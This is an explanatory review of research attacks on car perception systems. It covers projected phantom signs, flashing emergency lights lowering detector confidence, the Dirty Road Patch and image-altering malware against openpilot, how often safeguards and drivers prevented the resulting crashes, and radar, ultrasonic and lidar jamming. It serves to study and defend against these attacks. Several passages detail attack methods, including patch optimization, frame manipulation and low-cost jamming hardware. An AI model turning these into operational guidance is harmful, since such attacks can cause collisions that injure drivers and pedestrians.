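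A projected stop sign also differs from the adversarial examples in earlier sign attacks because it contains no calculated pattern, and a person would agree that it shows a stop sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* likewise describes the projected lane lines among its test attacks as exploiting the model's intended function. A person usually rejects the phantom because of its surroundings, such as the advertisement it appears in or the tree it shines on.

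This explains the camera's error but not why the car reacted. The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance, and a projected person has no depth for them to measure. The researchers infer that when the camera and the depth sensors disagreed, the software acted on the camera. They call this a "better safe than sorry" policy.

The researchers inferred it from the car's behavior, without seeing Tesla's rules for combining sensor data. The pedestrian test supports the inference fairly well, because the car braked for something only the camera could have detected. The advertisement is weaker evidence, because radar cannot read even a real stop sign and the television gave the depth sensors a solid object to detect.

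If this was Tesla's policy, there is a good argument for it. A car that braked only when two kinds of sensor agreed would ignore phantoms, but it would also ignore any real pedestrian that one sensor missed. Nassi told WIRED that such a system would probably have some accidents.

Charlie Miller, then in charge of autonomous vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, disagreed that the tradeoff was unavoidable. He said that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would not have been susceptible, and that these attacks would have failed on most truly autonomous cars. The Ben-Gurion team did not test any car with lidar. Miller's answer is plausible for robotaxis with lidar, but it does not help owners of cars without it. Some manufacturers have since removed radar and ultrasonic sensors as well, so the camera images are the only evidence that an object is fake.

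The team told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in a series of emails. Tesla replied that the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over, which it had also told Keen Lab. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, answered that people do not use Autopilot that way. Neither company responded to WIRED.

### Four networks to detect a phantom

The researchers also proposed a defense that uses only the camera, so a carmaker could add it without new sensors. They call it GhostBusters. When the ordinary detector finds a road sign, four small neural networks each examine a different aspect of it:

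- **Light:** the brightness of the sign. A projection gives off more light than a painted sign, and the car's headlights wash out its details.
- **Surface:** the colors and texture of the sign itself. Bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- **Context:** the area around the sign, with the sign removed. A sign belongs on a post and not in the middle of a tree.
- **Depth:** the movement of the scene between two frames. As the car moves, a real sign shifts against the background, while a projected sign shifts together with the wall behind it.

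A fifth network combines their outputs to classify the sign as real or fake. The team separated the tasks because a single network might rely almost entirely on brightness, and an attacker would need to correct only the brightness to fool it. For 90% of the images, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others.

To train GhostBusters, the researchers recorded real signs while driving through a city at night, then drove past signs projected onto nine kinds of surface. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) reports that on 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Phantoms fooled seven public sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time, but adding GhostBusters reduced the average to below 1%. Checking one sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

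The researchers chose a decision threshold that produced no false alarms, so this result needs careful interpretation. A false alarm would make the car ignore a real stop sign, and even a very low rate would matter across millions of cars. The test was too small to rule out such a rate. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700.

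The test data also closely resembled the training data. Both used night footage from the same recordings, and the phantoms in both were projected, whereas the Tesla had stopped for a sign on a screen. GhostBusters examines only road signs, so in this form it would not have prevented the braking for a projected pedestrian. The researchers expect its depth network to detect projected people easily because real people, unlike signs, are not flat, but they did not report testing this.

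The researchers tested GhostBusters against eight white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defense works. Under these attacks, the combined system was on average more than 50% more accurate than any of its four parts alone. Such attacks would be harder on a real street, because a projector cannot change the shape of a wall or the position of the sun. No one has reported GhostBusters running in a production car.

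### Flashing lights and lost detections

Light can also make a detector fail to detect a real object. Several of the same researchers studied this after reports that Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire trucks. They first released the work in 2024 as EpileptiCar, and Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) expanded it in *PaniCar*.

An object detector gives each object a *confidence score* between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores anything below a chosen threshold. The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with a red and blue light bar, then ran four open detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the recording. For the first 15 seconds the lights were off, and the detectors scored the car above 0.9. When the lights came on, the scores fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4 in three detectors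 that the team plotted together. In the most extreme pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The cause is lens flare. Bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads color over the image of the car, which then looks less like the cars in the detector's training data. When the lamp goes dark, the flare disappears and the score recovers.

The team supported this explanation by analyzing the scores with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. With the lights on, the scores of all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second. A light sensor pointed at the lamp gave the same frequency. With the lights off, neither the scores nor the sensor signal had this peak.

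Darkness made the effect stronger. In videos recorded five meters from the car as day turned to night, the lowest Faster R-CNN score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. A slower shutter also made the scores less stable, but the camera's frame rate made no difference.

The researchers tested 14 light patterns, seven from a blue lamp and seven from a red and blue one. Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with the blue lamp, but a fifth of its scores were below 0.4 with the red and blue lamp. A separate test found no effect of color, so the difference probably came from the flash patterns or the lamps themselves.

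With a lower threshold, the system would detect more of these cars but also make more false detections. A carmaker that sets the threshold low to avoid missing a fire truck may therefore make its cars easier to fool with a phantom.

Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers and found that none compensated for the loss. This is surprising because trackers follow objects between frames and should help with brief gaps. Many can keep an object in memory for longer than one flash cycle, which lasts less than 0.8 seconds at 1.3 flashes per second. However, the team compared confidence scores with and without a tracker, which doesn't show whether a car's software would have lost track of the vehicle between flashes.

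### Commercial cameras, open detectors

*PaniCar* lists seven commercial systems: a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and five dashcams branded HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The 2024 version listed only the dashcams. In both versions, the researchers used these products as cameras and ran the recorded video through the four open detectors, so every confidence score in the study came from those detectors.

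The study therefore has no results on the decisions that commercial systems made. It does not report whether the Tesla's software lost sight of the Honda, whether any dashcam failed to give a warning, or whether any car would have braked. Only three of the five dashcams offered vehicle detection. In the phantom experiments, by contrast, the Tesla's own software applied the brakes and the Mobileye unit's own software displayed the false speed limit.

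The flare appeared in footage from all seven cameras, including the Tesla's, so it is not a defect of one cheap lens. A carmaker's own network could still behave differently on the same images, especially if its training data included many emergency vehicles at night. Feldman and colleagues say that someone still has to check whether their findings transfer to Tesla's detectors.

### Removing the flare

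The team's proposed fix is called Caracetamol, from "car" and the painkiller paracetamol. In the 2025 design, one network removes the flare from each frame and passes the cleaned image to a copy of the car's detector given extra training on emergency lights. The original detector still processes the unaltered frame, so that the system doesn't miss anything it would have found before, and a final step merges the two sets of detections.

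Few public images show emergency lights at night, so the researchers added artificial ones to about 27,500 night photographs for training. They then tested the detectors on real YouTube videos. YOLO's average score for the cars rose from 0.50 to 0.71, and the share of detections scoring above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. Faster R-CNN's average rose from 0.63 to 0.81 with both the extra training and flare removal, and the extra training alone brought it to 0.80. SSD gained much less, rising from 0.49 to 0.56.

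Existing flare-removal programs make a picture look better to people, but none of the four the team tried noticeably raised the detectors' scores, and most were too slow for live video.

Caracetamol has drawbacks that these averages do not show. YOLO's confidence scores became steadier partly because the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. A carmaker that sets a high confidence threshold might therefore lose detections. The team measured confidence only for cars that were present and did not report how often the new system detected cars that were not there. Its speed of up to 50 frames per second covers only the flare removal and one detector, while the full design runs two detectors.

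### Tesla's crashes into emergency vehicles

Real crashes motivated this research. WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System* reports about 16 collisions between Teslas using Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles from 2018 to 2021. NHTSA investigated for three years and concluded that Autopilot did not adequately ensure that drivers paid attention and stayed in control. A broad recall of the software followed.

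Nassi told WIRED that his team suspected the lights from the beginning, because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks have different shapes and sizes. But emergency vehicles at the roadside are also stationary, and they often stand partly in a lane or at an odd angle. Researchers cannot separate these possible causes using the 16 crashes alone, because investigators grouped the crashes by the kind of vehicle the Teslas hit. They would need to compare them with cases involving parked vehicles without flashing lights.

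Teslas of that period also used radar, and the researchers do not know why it failed to prevent the crashes. In their distance tests, they filmed the car from at most 30 meters, which a car at 65 mph covers in about a second. The tests therefore provide little evidence about detection at the distances where a driver or a computer would have to start braking on a highway. NHTSA's finding about driver attention also explains part of each crash, whatever the camera detected, because an alert driver could have braked.

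Feldman and colleagues say on their project page that they do not know whether the effect caused the 16 crashes. Nassi told WIRED, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego who was not involved in the study, called the research sound and compared the effect to a person's momentary blindness.

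NHTSA gave some support for a connection between emergency lights and driver-assistance failures in general. It told the team that it knew of some systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances, but it did not name Tesla or describe the circumstances. Tesla thanked the researchers and said its bug-bounty program did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. That reply was odd because an ordinary police car could cause the problem.

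A fairly simple direct test would be to drive a Tesla toward a soft dummy car on a closed track at night, with flashing lights on in half of the runs, and record when the Tesla brakes. Feldman and colleagues had access to a Model 3 but report using it only to record video.

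## Road patches against openpilot, and the driver as a safeguard

To trace an attack from the camera to the steering wheel, researchers need a driving system they can inspect. comma.ai publishes openpilot's code and trained driving model, which makes white-box attacks possible, while Tesla and Mobileye keep theirs secret. openpilot has therefore become the usual target for research on how a perception attack would change the way a production car drives.

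Openpilot runs on a $999 device that has its own cameras, sits on the windshield and connects by cable to the car's control network, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-industry magazine 汽车商业评论. In some cars openpilot controls both steering and speed, while in others it only steers and the factory cruise control handles speed and braking.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) call openpilot the only open-source Level 2 system in production. They add that Consumer Reports ranked it above 17 other systems, so researchers are not choosing an unusually weak product.

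### Out of the lane before the driver can react

The best-known attack on openpilot is the Dirty Road Patch, which Sato and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2021. Because a Level 2 system relies on its driver, they counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the edge of its lane before an attentive driver could take over.

A car in the center of a lane has to move sideways by

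(*L* − *C*)/2

to touch the line, where *L* is the width of the lane and *C* the width of the car. For a Toyota RAV4, including its mirrors, this comes to 0.735 meters on a standard US highway and 0.285 meters on a narrow local road. The local-road threshold is only about the length of a shoe, and touching a line is not yet a crash.

The time limit was 2.5 seconds, based on California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognize a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance uses three seconds, but the team chose the shortest official figure it found to avoid overstating the attack's effectiveness.

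The patch looks like a repaired section of asphalt with pale dirt on it. The researchers allowed only gray marks darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covered a real lane line, they redrew the line in the same place. A person would therefore still see the correct lane, and the car would still be on a marked road, within its operational design domain. Keen Lab's fake-lane stickers had not met that condition.

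### Why one misread frame is not enough

openpilot limits how quickly it turns the wheel. In the cars the team studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees between two camera frames. At 45 mph, a single misread frame moves the car by no more than 0.3 millimeters, however wrong the detected lane is.

The patch therefore has to mislead the model in many consecutive frames. But once the car starts to turn, its camera views the patch from a new position, so frames recorded on a normal drive no longer match what it would capture. Finding a good pattern also takes many rounds of search, too many to record a new drive for each one.

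The team solved this by calculating the missing frames from a single recorded drive:

1. The program converts a camera frame into a view from above and inserts the patch.
2. It converts the result back into the camera's view and gives it to openpilot, which returns a steering command.
3. A simple model of the car's motion calculates where that command would take it.
4. The program shifts and rotates the next overhead image to match the car's new position, then repeats the process.

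Stretching a flat image distorts its edges, but openpilot uses only the central part of the frame, which stays complete.

### Bending the planned path

The researchers also needed a quantity for the search to optimize. An attack on a sign detector can lower the probability the detector assigns to a stop sign being in the image, but a lane detector outputs the shape of the lane, not a probability of this kind.

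The search also could not optimize the steering angle directly. The program that turns the detected lane into a steering command includes steps that cannot be differentiated, so there is no usable gradient from the steering angle back to the pixels.

The team used the step in between. openpilot fits curves to the detected lane lines and calculates a desired path, which the controller then tries to follow. If the path bends left, the car steers left. The search therefore tries to bend the path as much as possible while keeping the dirt faint. Slightly simplified, it minimizes

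*ℒ* = −*s* Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(*d*) + λ Σₜ ‖Ωₜ‖

The index *t* numbers the camera frames, and *d* is a point along the road ahead. The curve ρₜ(*d*) gives the sideways position of the desired path at each point, and ρₜ′(*d*) is its slope. The sign *s* is +1 for an attack to the left and −1 for one to the right. The last term penalizes dirt patterns that stand out, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The path in each frame also depends on earlier frames, because the model carries information forward.

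In each round, the program calculates how each pixel of the patch affects this total, averages the results over all frames and adjusts the pattern. It then removes any change that would not look like dirt and simulates the drive again. It stops when the simulated car has moved far enough sideways. The team also added blur and small random errors in the car's position, so that the pattern would not work only on a perfect approach.

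### Results on recorded drives

Sato and colleagues tested the attack on openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They chose 40 ten-second clips from drives recorded in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Attacking each clip once to the left and once to the right gave 80 scenarios.

With the faintest dirt pattern, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average. With either of the two stronger patterns, it succeeded in every scenario and took about 0.89 seconds on average. All three averages are well below the 2.5-second limit.

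The patches were 5.4 meters wide, broader than a highway lane, and up to 36 meters long. When they were limited to 12 meters long, the success rate fell to 66%. The researchers also tested a solid white line drawn in the same area, a stronger version of Keen Lab's stickers. On marked roads, the line attack succeeded in 54% of scenarios at 36 meters but only 2.5% at 12 meters.

The attack usually worked even when the car wasn't in the position the patch was designed for. It succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the car's position was off by an average of one meter, and at least 88% of the time when the car started near the edges of the lane.

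A driver can prevent the attack by noticing the patch early, so the team surveyed 100 people with driving experience, showing them images from the driver's view and asking whether they would take over. At 2.5 seconds before the lane departure, fewer than 15% said they would take over for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean patch. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the patch took effect.

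The survey shows that few people regard dirt on a road as a reason to intervene. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave once the car began to swerve, because they were looking at still images. The survey also excluded anyone who would have taken over on the normal road, which removed the most cautious drivers.

Filtering the camera image was a poor defense. The team tried five methods, including compression and blurring, and each could weaken the attack. But at settings that didn't impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

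### Paper roads, a simulator and a Camry

All of those results came from patches inserted into recorded images. To test whether a printed patch would also work through a real camera, the researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's own device at it. The software output a steering angle of 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees the team had calculated.

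The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, with a steering angle of at least 20 degrees in each. The brightest matched an overcast midday, so the test did not cover direct sunlight. The camera was also stationary, which removed vibration and motion blur.

The next test connected openpilot 0.6.6 to a driving simulator. The patch steered the car into a concrete barrier on a highway at 65 mph and into an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph. The car crashed from all 18 starting positions on both roads, after an average of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, the car stayed within two centimeters of its normal path.

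Sato and colleagues then installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and replaced the output of the lane-detection model with false lane lines recorded in the simulator. They did not lay a patch on a road because they had no private test site and considered a public road too dangerous. They drove at about 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes standing just outside the lane.

The Camry hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false lane lines and in none of the ten runs without them. This shows that a real car carries out the wrong steering and that none of its other features prevents it. Whether a full-size patch would produce the false lane lines remains untested.

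The car's other safety features did little:

- **Lane departure warning** never sounded, because it relied on the same false lane lines.
- **Forward collision warning** sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
- **Automatic emergency braking** never activated.

The researchers suggest that Toyota's system brakes only when a crash is almost certain, to avoid stopping for no reason. It may also have failed to brake because the obstacles were cardboard boxes. Emergency braking is designed mainly to detect vehicles and people, so this failure does not show that it would ignore a truck.

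### A false distance to the car ahead

A driving system can also crash by misjudging the vehicle in front. Adaptive cruise control estimates that vehicle's distance and speed, then accelerates or brakes to keep a safe gap. Zhou and colleagues attacked this function in openpilot 0.8.9 by making the car ahead seem farther away than it was.

Zhou and colleagues assume that malicious software is already running on the device. The software alters each camera image before it reaches the driving model, so the attack uses no physical object. They thought a driver would easily notice the large printed patch that an earlier attack had placed on the back of a truck.

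The malicious software starts only when an error would be dangerous, with the car close behind another vehicle and moving faster than it. It then changes a small area of the image around that vehicle, concentrating on the pixels that most affect the distance estimate. A new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, which is too little time to search for a pattern from scratch, so the software moves and resizes the previous pattern and continues the search from there.

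The team tested the attack in the CARLA simulator, with openpilot approaching a slower car at 60 mph. Without any safeguards, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Choosing the moment at random reduced the collision rate to 3.5%, and using random pixels reduced it to 0.7%.

The researchers then added a simulated driver, openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking, and automatic emergency braking. The attack still caused a collision in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking was off or used the altered images, and in 48.7% when it had its own camera. Emergency braking often started too late because the false distance changed the car's speed gradually.

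Someone with this much access could also send false acceleration commands directly. Zhou and colleagues tried this and found it less effective when emergency braking was on, with collisions in 20.3% of runs. Altering the camera images misled both the driving system and the braking system, but the false commands left the images intact, so the braking system could still detect the car ahead.

Adding radar reduced the error in their simulations, because openpilot combined the radar and camera estimates, but the cars still collided.

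For a physical test, the team installed openpilot in a 2020 Lexus NX and built a dummy car from plastic pipe, with a photograph of a car's rear on the back. Two small remote-controlled robots moved the dummy. Without the attack, the Lexus recognized the dummy and followed it at about 5 mph. With the attack, the Lexus hit the dummy even though emergency braking was on. A warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact.

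This experiment went further than the Camry test because the driving model itself processed the altered images in a moving car. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, and a plastic frame probably reflects radar much less than a real car. They reported the attack to comma.ai but do not describe a response.

### How often safeguards prevented the crash

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the safeguards separately. The team, which included two researchers who had worked on the cruise-control attack, connected openpilot 0.9.7 to another simulator, MetaDrive, and created six highway situations, such as a car ahead braking suddenly or another car cutting in.

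The researchers inserted errors directly into the model's output instead of trying to fool the model, and based the size of the errors on the two earlier attacks. One test made the car ahead seem farther away, another changed the planned curve of the road, and a third did both. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident, either a collision with the car ahead or a departure from the lane.

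The simulated driver noticed a problem immediately, for example when a warning sounded or the car came within half a meter of a lane line, but did not act until 2.5 seconds later. The table gives the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
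| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor was the best protection against a false distance. It prevented every collision, while the driver prevented fewer than half. In the cruise-control study, by contrast, half of the attacks still succeeded against an independent camera. The two studies used different speeds, simulators and versions of openpilot, so the 100% prevention rate applies only to these scenarios.

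Nothing worked nearly as well against false steering. Emergency braking helped in some runs, but only because there was always another car ahead, and braking for it happened to stop the car before it left the lane. On an empty road, like those in the Dirty Road Patch scenarios, the system would have had nothing to brake for.

Safeguards could also interfere with each other. Against the combined error, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding emergency braking and command limits reduced this to 52%. The braking system had priority, so it overrode the driver's attempt to steer back.

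Some of these figures are rough. The driver did better against both errors together than against either one alone, which is hard to explain. In the first row, the published accident rates for a false distance imply that the driver prevented 48% of accidents, not the stated 40%. openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly, so the safeguards were partly making up for openpilot's ordinary weaknesses.

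Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with faster and slower drivers. Against false steering, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. Quick reactions clearly helped, although the rates between these extremes rise and fall irregularly.

### Does a supervising driver make these attacks unrealistic?

Tesla told Keen Lab that the lab's lane attack was not a realistic concern because drivers can always override Autopilot. comma.ai makes a more detailed case for relying on the driver in its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, which sets out three principles: the driver must pay attention, be able to take back control immediately, and have time to react because the car cannot change its path too quickly.

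openpilot enforces the last two outside the driving model. The panda, the interface device between openpilot and the car, stops sending commands when the driver presses the brake, and it limits the steering and acceleration that openpilot can request. The post concludes that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network." A camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention.

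This argument is strong because it starts from the premise that the network will make mistakes. comma.ai warns on its *Limitations* page that "unexpected steering may occur" even without an attacker. Users have driven more than 400 million miles with openpilot, and they presumably correct such errors all the time. To the driver, a malicious patch causes one more bad output, which can be ended by braking like any other.

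The weak point of relying on the driver is reaction time. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, openpilot's steering limits allow the car to move one meter sideways in 0.9 seconds. A car in the center of a highway lane needs to move only 0.735 meters to reach the line. openpilot can therefore leave its lane in less than 0.9 seconds without breaking its own safety rules, and the Dirty Road Patch took about that long to push the car out. The limits prevent a violent swerve, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would not have enough time to keep the car in its lane.

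Drivers' actual reaction time is less certain. The 2.5-second figure is for braking for a visible hazard, and a driver with both hands on the wheel would feel it turn and might respond sooner. The Keen Lab researchers who continued the Tesla work used 1.20 to 1.35 seconds as a typical reaction time, which is still longer than 0.9 seconds.

Drivers who are used to automation may also react much more slowly. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers did not react in time to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed. None of the three teams ran the most direct test, which would measure how real drivers respond to a sudden swerve or a false distance.

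Whether the driver can recover also depends on what is beside the car. A driver who reacts after 1.3 seconds can probably steer back without harm if the next lane is empty, but may be too late if there is a barrier or an oncoming truck. The simulated crashes happened after 0.97 and 1.36 seconds.

The argument also depends on the driver paying constant attention. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on driver supervision, argues that expecting people to react instantly to rare errors is asking them to be "superhuman", and that telling them to pay attention will not be enough. Drivers get less practice at correcting a system as it improves. The simulated drivers in both studies never looked away, so real drivers would probably prevent fewer crashes than the table suggests.

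Driver monitoring is meant to close this gap, but its makers do not promise that it will. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the monitoring may fail to alert an inattentive driver. Some 2026 reports also described drivers deliberately defeating these systems. comma.ai's safety page states that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

Crashes that involved no attacker show that driver supervision can fail. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The cars had apparently failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles, or to vehicles merging into their lane.

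In one of these crashes, in Louisiana in February, a Toyota hit an empty police car with its warning lights on, and two passengers died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation, reports that the Toyota was running a modified version of openpilot called FrogPilot. The investigation is at an early stage, and 汽车商业评论 points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. If openpilot was driving, neither the software nor the driver prevented these crashes.

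These attacks remain realistic even when a driver is supervising. The manufacturers are right that an alert driver can prevent many crashes, and tests that leave the driver out exaggerate the danger. But in Chen's simulations, a fully attentive driver prevented only about half of the accidents caused by false steering. The injected error was also fairly mild, equivalent to at most 10 degrees of steering, whereas the miniature patch made openpilot request more than 20 degrees.

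### What carries over to other cars

Sato and colleagues could not test their patch on Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise. They argued that other systems probably share the weakness because those systems also use neural networks, and Zhou and colleagues made much the same argument about cruise control. The argument is plausible for the general method, since an attacker with full access to another model could run a similar search on it, but it is much less convincing for a particular patch.

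The researchers designed patches for three versions of openpilot, and each patch worked on the other two versions only 63% of the time on average. All three versions came from the same company and did the same job, so a patch would probably transfer less well to a network that another company had trained on different data. In the tests on traffic signs, most published attacks failed on production cars.

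Findings that depend on a system's layout should carry over better. If lane-keeping and lane departure warning use the same lane detector, one error can disable both, whichever company built the system. The same applies to cruise control and emergency braking that share a camera. An outsider cannot always tell how a closed system divides these tasks, but a manufacturer can check its own design.

openpilot itself has changed a great deal since these experiments. According to the release post *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai began shipping models in 2021 that no longer refer to lane lines. The Dirty Road Patch worked by bending a path calculated largely from those lines. An attacker could try to bend the newer model's path directly, but the old patches might have no effect on it.

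In 2025, version 0.10 introduced what *openpilot 0.10* calls an "entirely new training architecture", and comma.ai trained the 0.11 model entirely in a learned simulation. The models have also grown. The image-processing part alone of a recent production model described in *Lao Siji* has 352.9 million parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the whole model in version 0.7.0. A larger network trained on more varied scenes may be harder to fool, but size alone does not guarantee this.

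No published study appears to have attacked openpilot version 0.10 or 0.11. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) ran openpilot in a simulator on roads that looked misleading, but their patterns were not calculated to fool a particular model. The tests on version 0.9.7 inserted errors after the network had run, so they show how the rest of the car handles a mistake, not how easily an attacker could cause one. The Lexus experiment, in which altered images misled the network on a real road, used version 0.8.9.

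## Interference with radar, ultrasonic and lidar sensors

The attacks on perception described so far all worked through a camera. Many cars also have sensors that measure distance directly, by sending out a signal and detecting its echo. Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers use sound, radar uses radio waves and lidar uses laser pulses. Anyone nearby can send these sensors a signal of the same kind, though a sticker on the road does not affect them.

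### Distance from an echo

An ultrasonic sensor or a lidar calculates the distance to an object as

*d* = *ct*/2

where *t* is the time until the echo returns and *c* is the speed of the signal. The result is halved because the signal travels out and back. Sound covers about 340 meters per second, so an echo from two meters away takes almost 12 milliseconds. Light is so fast that an error of one billionth of a second moves a lidar reading by 15 centimeters.

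Car radars commonly send a continuous wave whose frequency climbs at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has moved on, and the gap between the two grows with distance. If the frequency climbs at rate *m* and the gap is Δ*f*, then

*d* = *c*Δ*f*/(2*m*)

for an object that is not moving relative to the car. Relative motion shifts the frequency too, so the radar compares ramps of different steepness to work out distance and speed separately.

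*Jamming* masks the real echo with a stronger signal. *Spoofing* sends a signal that the sensor registers as its own echo, and the signal's timing determines where the false object appears. Jamming is easier because the signal only has to have the right general form and be strong enough.

Jamming can make a sensor give a false reading without reporting a fault. In *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Xu and Liu (2016) jammed eight stand-alone ultrasonic sensors. Some registered the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle right in front of them. Others raised their detection threshold to suppress the noise, which also suppressed the real echo, so they reported no obstacle.

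### A camera and a lidar in the laboratory

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues published the first lidar spoofing attack in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They tested two commercial products, a Mobileye C2-270 warning camera and an ibeo LUX 3 lidar, using parts that cost less than $60. Both products were stationary, indoors and not connected to a car.

The team shone lights at the Mobileye camera from 0.5 to 2 meters away. A laser pointer hid part of the scene, and an array of infrared LEDs almost completely blinded the camera in a dark room. The paper gives a blinding time of 5.3 seconds for the array, which includes about five seconds when the light was on. The camera could not adapt to the light, but it recovered 0.3 seconds after the light went off and suffered no lasting effect.

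In the most realistic test, the camera faced a tablet playing dashcam footage and received a vehicle speed of 130 km/h from a simulator. With the laser on, the warning display went blank and no longer showed the vehicle ahead.

The researchers placed a wall one meter from the lidar and recorded the sensor's pulses. They then sent back delayed copies, which made false walls appear at about 40, 50 and 70 meters. The lidar's own software classified these as large unknown objects and occasionally as cars, but it could not track them consistently. It gave one false wall three different identities in less than half a second.

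The team's electronics were too slow to create a fake object closer than 20 meters. Petit and colleagues did no range tests with the lidar, although TechSpot's *Self driving car sensors can hacked using laser* reported that the attack worked from up to 330 feet. That figure matches the 100-meter range the researchers give for the laser component. They expected spoofing at that distance to be difficult, because the attacker first has to pick up the lidar's pulses, which would be almost 1.5 meters apart there.

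### Jamming a Tesla Model S

After testing standalone sensors, Yan's team jammed the parking sensors on Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Tesla models. Each car stopped reporting an obstacle it had just detected. On the Model S, the jamming worked from up to 10 meters away.

The researchers then had the Tesla move itself using its self-parking feature and Summon, which parks the car with the driver outside. With the jammer on, the car did not respond to obstacles and hit them. This is the paper's only result in which interference caused a collision. The jammer had to be within 20 centimeters of the car, or within one meter with a stronger signal source. The paper does not give the number of runs.

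Spoofing the ultrasonic sensors was less precise. A parking sensor uses only the first echo, so a false one has to arrive before the real one, within a listening period of less than 12 milliseconds. The car sends its pulses at irregular intervals, about 100 milliseconds or more apart. The team therefore sent false pulses continually and hoped some would arrive in time. The distance readings mostly jumped at random, but the display sometimes showed an obstacle where there was none.

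In the radar tests, the Model S stood two to three meters from a cart full of equipment, which the dashboard showed as a car. The car disappeared from the dashboard when the researchers turned on the jammer and came back when they turned it off. They repeated this many times, with Autopilot on and off. Radar spoofing was much less successful. The displayed distance changed periodically while the researchers were adjusting the signal, but they could not set it to a chosen value.

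The radar result is weaker evidence than it looks because the target was an equipment cart, which does not resemble the back of a car, so the camera may never have recognized it. The camera might have kept a real vehicle on the display after the radar lost it. The test also does not show how Autopilot would have responded at speed.

CleanTechnica's *Researchers Expose Potential Tesla Model S Autopilot Vulnerabilities* (2016) put the cheapest set-up for interfering with ultrasonic sensors at $40 and described radar jamming as expensive. It also reported that Autopilot shut down and told the driver to take over when the researchers tried to blind the Tesla's camera, which is the right response to a sensor that has stopped working.

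Tesla replied that the attacks could not be reproduced outside the lab, according to Sophos' *Tesla Model S autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016). Xu said she did not want to suggest that "the sky is falling." Nassi and colleagues, who projected road signs for a Mobileye unit, later argued that neither Petit's attacks nor Yan's would work on a car being driven, because the attacker has to keep equipment at a particular distance from it. That criticism was fair for the experiments up to then, and it still holds for Yan's radar and ultrasonic tests, but it no longer holds for lidar.

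### Teslas without radar or ultrasonic sensors

Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America in 2021 and began leaving out ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Yan's radar and parking results therefore do not apply to cars built without these sensors. Older Teslas may still have the hardware, but an attack on it matters only if their current software uses the readings.

The change also removed a possible check on the camera, although the phantom tests suggested that a Tesla with radar acted on the camera's detections anyway.

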